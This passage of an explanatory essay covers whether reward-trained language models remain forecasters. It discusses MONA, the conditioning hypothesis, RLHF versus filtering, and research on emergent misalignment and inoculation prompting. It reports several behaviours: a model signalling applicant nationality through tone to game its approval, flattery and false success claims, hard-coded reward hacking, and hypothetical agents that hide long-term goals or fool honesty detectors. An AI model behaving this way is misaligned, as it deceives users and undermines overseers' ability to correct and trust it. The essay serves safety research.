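The protection also depends on not using results to decide approval. In one test, a fixed copy of the loan model finished the task, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The trick returned, because the trained model learned to signal the applicant's nationality to this copy through its tone. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original result in the grid game and began testing forms of approval that a model learns.

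MONA doesn't address replies that are rewarded immediately, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which could get a thumbs-up on the same message, or a false claim that a booking had succeeded, which pleased the user right away. MONA would remove the incentive to nudge an undecided user towards harm to get a better rating later, as long as the overseer didn't approve of the nudge.

Approval is a prediction of what will work, so it can bring back the errors that live trials avoid, as when the rater in the earlier example scored letters by the charities' track records.

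## Whether the trained model still works as a forecaster

Before outcome training, a language model's probabilities are a forecast of text. Training on gifts, clicks or approval changes those probabilities for reasons other than accuracy. The new probabilities could still be a forecast of what people would write in some special circumstance, such as when the writer is a skilled fund-raiser. If so, a developer who knew the circumstance could predict how the model would behave in situations that training never covered.

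A model's ability to forecast events when asked is separate from its ability to predict text. The models trained on Polymarket questions stated fairly well-calibrated probabilities for events, but the probability such a model gives to each word of its own reasoning doesn't necessarily predict what anyone would write.

### The conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that the trained model is well described as the original predictor conditioned on some fact, and not as an agent that pursues reward. Hubinger and colleagues call it "plausible, but uncertain". It needs three premises:

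1. Pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of text, produces a predictor.
2. Training on rewards changes the predictor much as conditioning would.
3. In new situations, the trained model behaves as the conditioned predictor would.

For the claim about pretraining, they compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data, from people writing web pages to developers collecting and filtering them. They argue that a good predictor of this data has to model more than one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

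Conditioning such a predictor on a text makes it infer what led to the text. In one of their examples, the text shows that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer a return home to family, while one with data showing that Hubinger grew up there might infer an earthquake. A predictor given a report that an appeal succeeded infers that the charity is probably famous. Developers can condition only on something that could appear in the data, such as a text reporting that a letter raised money, and not on the fact that it did.

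Accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model works as a forecaster. Hubinger and colleagues list other mechanisms that could do well in pretraining, including an agent with an unrelated long-term goal that predicts accurately only so that training doesn't change that goal. They think training on text prediction is less likely than most training to produce such an agent, because prediction is a simple goal to encode once a model understands the world, whereas satisfying human preferences is a complicated one. But the model also needs a rule for which data it is predicting, and they concede that the complexity of this rule could reduce the advantage.

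### How closely training resembles conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning. They rely on Korbak's result that this training approximates a Bayesian update, with the reward as the evidence.

The strength of the update is realistic only if β suits the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of each letter's success rate, β = 1 gives the correct update on learning that one of the model's letters succeeded. With β = 1/50, training counts that success fifty times, and the odds of a long letter rise to about 290,000 to 1. With no penalty (β = 0), training counts it infinitely many times.

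Developers often use a weak penalty or none. The paper argues that stopping training early also limits how far the model moves, and that in practice this may work about as well as an explicit penalty, though it acknowledges that Korbak's theorem doesn't cover early stopping.

Trained models also lose variety in ways that conditioning would not cause. Suppose donors like two opening lines equally and people use each half the time. A forecaster conditioned on what donors like would keep both at 50%. If a trained model always uses the same line, its KL penalty is only 0.69β, because the penalty depends on how likely the model's own outputs were before training. If a model trained to predict text gave the other line zero probability, its loss would be infinite the first time that line appeared. Hubinger and his co-authors take the loss of variety as a hint that trained models may depart from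 the ideal conditional in other ways too. They add that narrower outputs could be safer, since base models sometimes write things that no person would.

Even a perfect match between a model's outputs and a conditional distribution would be little evidence that the model still works as a forecaster. The model trained with β = 0.1 sends long letters 73% of the time. A forecaster that started from an even split would do the same after learning of an event that follows every long letter and 37% of short ones. One can construct such an event for almost any policy that uses only outputs the base model might have produced. The hypothesis that the model is still a forecaster is informative only if the event is a natural one, such as "a skilled fund-raiser wrote this", and if the model also behaves accordingly on prompts outside its training.

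### Which fact does a reward select?

Hubinger and colleagues hope that developers can choose a safe condition and then design a reward that selects it. For some rewards, the matching condition is obvious. Rewarding images that contain a cat, for example, is like conditioning on a cat being there. But a reward for helpfulness is consistent with both a predictor that has learned "this is a helpful AI" and one that has learned "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

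A reward for gifts has the same ambiguity. It might select an experienced fund-raiser or a swindler, who could write the same appeal but would respond very differently to a request for a refund. The developer could not learn from more data about appeals which of the two the model had learned to predict.

One proposal is to ask people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and use its logarithm as the reward. With β = 1, training then conditions the base model on the property as those people judge it. If a rater thinks one letter is 80% likely to be honest and another 40%, training doubles the odds of the first against the second. Another proposal is to use bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update. A reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 if β is 1 but about 22,000 if β is 0.1, so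 the bound limits the update very little unless the penalty is substantial.

Neither proposal removes the ambiguity. An estimate of 80% measures how honest a letter seems to the rater, so a good swindler's letters can also get high estimates.

### How a predictor could become an agent

A model that predicts what a helpful person would write could produce the same texts in training as a model that works out what will earn reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways that training could turn the predictor into the reward-seeker.

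A model that predicts people must contain some way of predicting how they plan. Training might first make the model predict a helpful planner, then remove everything except the planning and use that directly to choose outputs. Alternatively, training might favour the simplest model that scores well, whatever it started from. A description of exactly the right helpful person could be more complicated than a simple goal combined with an ability to work out what raters want. RLHF has to store that description in the network, whereas prompting avoids the added complexity by supplying it in words.

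The proposed way to prevent this stripping away is to mix ordinary text prediction into the training or use a KL penalty, so that the model still has to predict everything else. If training favours the simplest model, starting from a predictor gives much less protection.

### Is conditioning safer than reinforcement?

Instead of training the predictor on a reward, a developer could simply ask it for a highly rated text, as users of decision transformers ask for a high return. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, by Sam Marks, argues for this approach. Searching for the image that a classifier scores most strongly as a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, fur and ears, whereas a generative model asked for an image with the caption "cat" produces a normal cat. Similarly, a model that imitates high-scoring people will rarely knock over a vase if those people never did, even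 if knocking one over doesn't affect the score.

Marks is not very confident in these arguments. A model limited to imitation can't do much better than the best people in its record. It may act strangely on unfamiliar inputs, and deception may differ so little from ordinary behaviour that it appears suddenly. Conditioning on an extreme rating can also exploit the raters' mistakes, as reward training does.

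Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, wrote that RLHF seemed no worse for making models helpful than prompting or filtering, which means generating many texts and keeping the ones that score well. A commenter, davidad, objected that raters prefer an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, writing that looks well reasoned tends to be well reasoned. Davidad argued that filtering preserves this correlation, while reinforcement learning breaks it by optimising only for appearance. Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights the base distribution, so it does not generally exploit raters more than picking the best of several samples would.

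Marks replied with an example developed with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. In it, a model divides its effort among three skills: making text both true and persuasive, making it only true, and making it only persuasive. The developer wants the text to be true, but raters measure how persuasive it is.

Suppose each skill has a weight of 1/3, and their strengths vary independently from text to text, with averages of 1, 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The average text then scores 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Texts that score 2 for persuasiveness average 1.17 for truth, because a persuasive text is probably strong in the skill that also makes text true. A filter would find a text at least that persuasive about once in 59 attempts. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, it puts all the weight on the third skill, which has the highest average. Persuasiveness then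 averages 2 and truth averages 0.

Marks concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens a skill according to how much it causes high reward, whereas filtering strengthens it according only to how well it correlates with high reward. The model learned something false about gifts from that correlation in the letters example, but the correlation helps here because it carries information about truth that the reward lacks.

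Paul Christiano pointed out that the reinforced model in this example can't produce the distribution that filtering gives, because its weights must sum to one. He argued that with a KL penalty, the two methods could differ only because of this kind of limit on the model. Marks agreed that the model was too restricted and gave the example little weight beyond its distinction between causes and correlations. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suspected that filtering seems safer only because people rarely filter very strongly.

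Another comment, by LawrenceC, describes a case where conditioning on a threshold is clearly safer than using a KL penalty. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence is mistakenly given a reward of 100,000. A model conditioned on a reward above 99 produces the bad sentence about once in 10,000 outputs. With a KL penalty, β must be more than about 7,200 to keep the bad sentence below half of all outputs. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has almost no effect on which ordinary sentences the model produces. Capping the reward would solve this problem, as it would for mistyped donations.

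A more basic challenge is that both methods select outputs for their effects. A predictor asked for a fundraising letter that raised a record sum writes the kind of letter it expects to have done so, so it's not obvious why it would be safer than a model rewarded for the donations its letters bring in. One answer is that if a text predictor had a goal, the goal would distort its predictions, and training on real text would correct the distortion. A model trained for reward doesn't have to match real text, so the distortion can remain.

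For example, suppose a developer rewards one model whenever a detector classifies its internal activity as honest, then trains a second model to copy the first one's texts. Only the first model's training could reward fooling the detector, which is a reason to expect a predictor to be easier to inspect. The predictor's texts are no safer, though, because a copied scam letter can still deceive people.

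### Narrow training with broad effects

If a predictor learns from training what kind of author is writing, that author's character should also show in its output on unrelated subjects. Experiments since 2025 have found changes of this sort, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

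In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4.1 with three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (earning the measured reward without doing the intended task), and the third contained only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar datasets without the odd or harmful feature, such as one of popular tastes, did not produce the effect.

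A calculation shows how inference about an author could cause this. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the author being malicious, and that malicious authors write insecure code half the time and honest ones 1% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two such answers by the same author, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the author is malicious. The model should then assign a higher probability to this author giving bad advice on other topics.

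Evidence from inside the models fits this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity that strongly pushes a normal model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most. The researchers think it represents a simulated character rather than a single trait, and call it the "toxic persona".

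*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looks for the source of such patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual patterns in a normal model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. In a search of a million web documents, the text linked to these patterns included recurring stories about villains and domination. Training had also strengthened patterns for sarcasm. This may help explain the recorder solos, because someone who says they love them in ordinary text is probably joking or trying to provoke.

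### Permission during training

If the model is inferring things about an author, another explanation for the behaviour should weaken those inferences. In the calculation above, both kinds of author would write insecure code if the user had asked for it, so the code would not be evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues tested a method based on this idea, called inoculation prompting. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from all three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

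The method can be selective. In a simpler test, researchers trained models on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals.

The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, a similar-sounding instruction that didn't mention errors had no such benefit. In another experiment, the instruction "You are Bob" didn't work like a direct instruction about Spanish until the researchers had taught the model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the two worked much alike. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

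In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used instructions that asked for the bad behaviour. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming answers that passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. With two of the four instructions that asked for such code, the model did better than before training, even though every training answer was hard-coded.

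Another experiment tested inoculation against a misleading correlation. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience prevented most of the accuracy loss that the correlation would otherwise have caused.

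The more an instruction made the original model misbehave, the better it usually protected the model, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. But the method can be fragile. In a test of flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Rival explanations

The model could produce these results without inferring anything about an author. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the network's general behaviour less. Alternatively, the broad change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument for this, along with work showing that different narrow datasets push models in nearly the same internal direction.

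*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the alignment from earlier training. Vetter's results partly support this, because patterns linked to safety and to the assistant's identity became weaker. But erosion alone doesn't explain why patterns from villain stories became stronger.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the author account. Misalignment rose when models learned to reward hack, but it stayed close to the level of models that never hacked if the instructions presented the hacking as acceptable. The researchers then tried to turn this excuse into a belief by training a model on synthetic documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended the belief in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably, but the belief did not prevent the misalignment. It should have helped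 if the model had been using all its beliefs to weigh evidence about an author. Perhaps an excuse works only if it appears in the training prompt, as Bob's name did, or perhaps the belief was too shallow to affect the inference.

Inoculation may also seem to work partly because tests fail to detect the misalignment that remains. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation can hide misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the training. Tan's inoculated models likewise became misaligned again under some later instructions, including one about writing secure code. A predictor could behave this way if it had learned that the malicious author appears only in certain contexts, but so could any network that had learned to associate a behavior with a cue.

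The internal evidence shows that trained models use patterns learned from stories about characters, but not whether they still use those patterns to predict. Hubinger and his co-authors fear that a model could stop predicting a villain and keep only the villain's planning. Such a model might activate the same patterns.

To help distinguish the two, a developer could prompt the fund-raising model with the start of a dull newsletter that contains no appeals, and vary the length of the excerpt. A predictor that had learned to expect text by a skilled fund-raiser should gradually shift to the newsletter's style as the excerpt gets longer. If the model still produces appeals for money however long the excerpt is, it is probably no longer forecasting.
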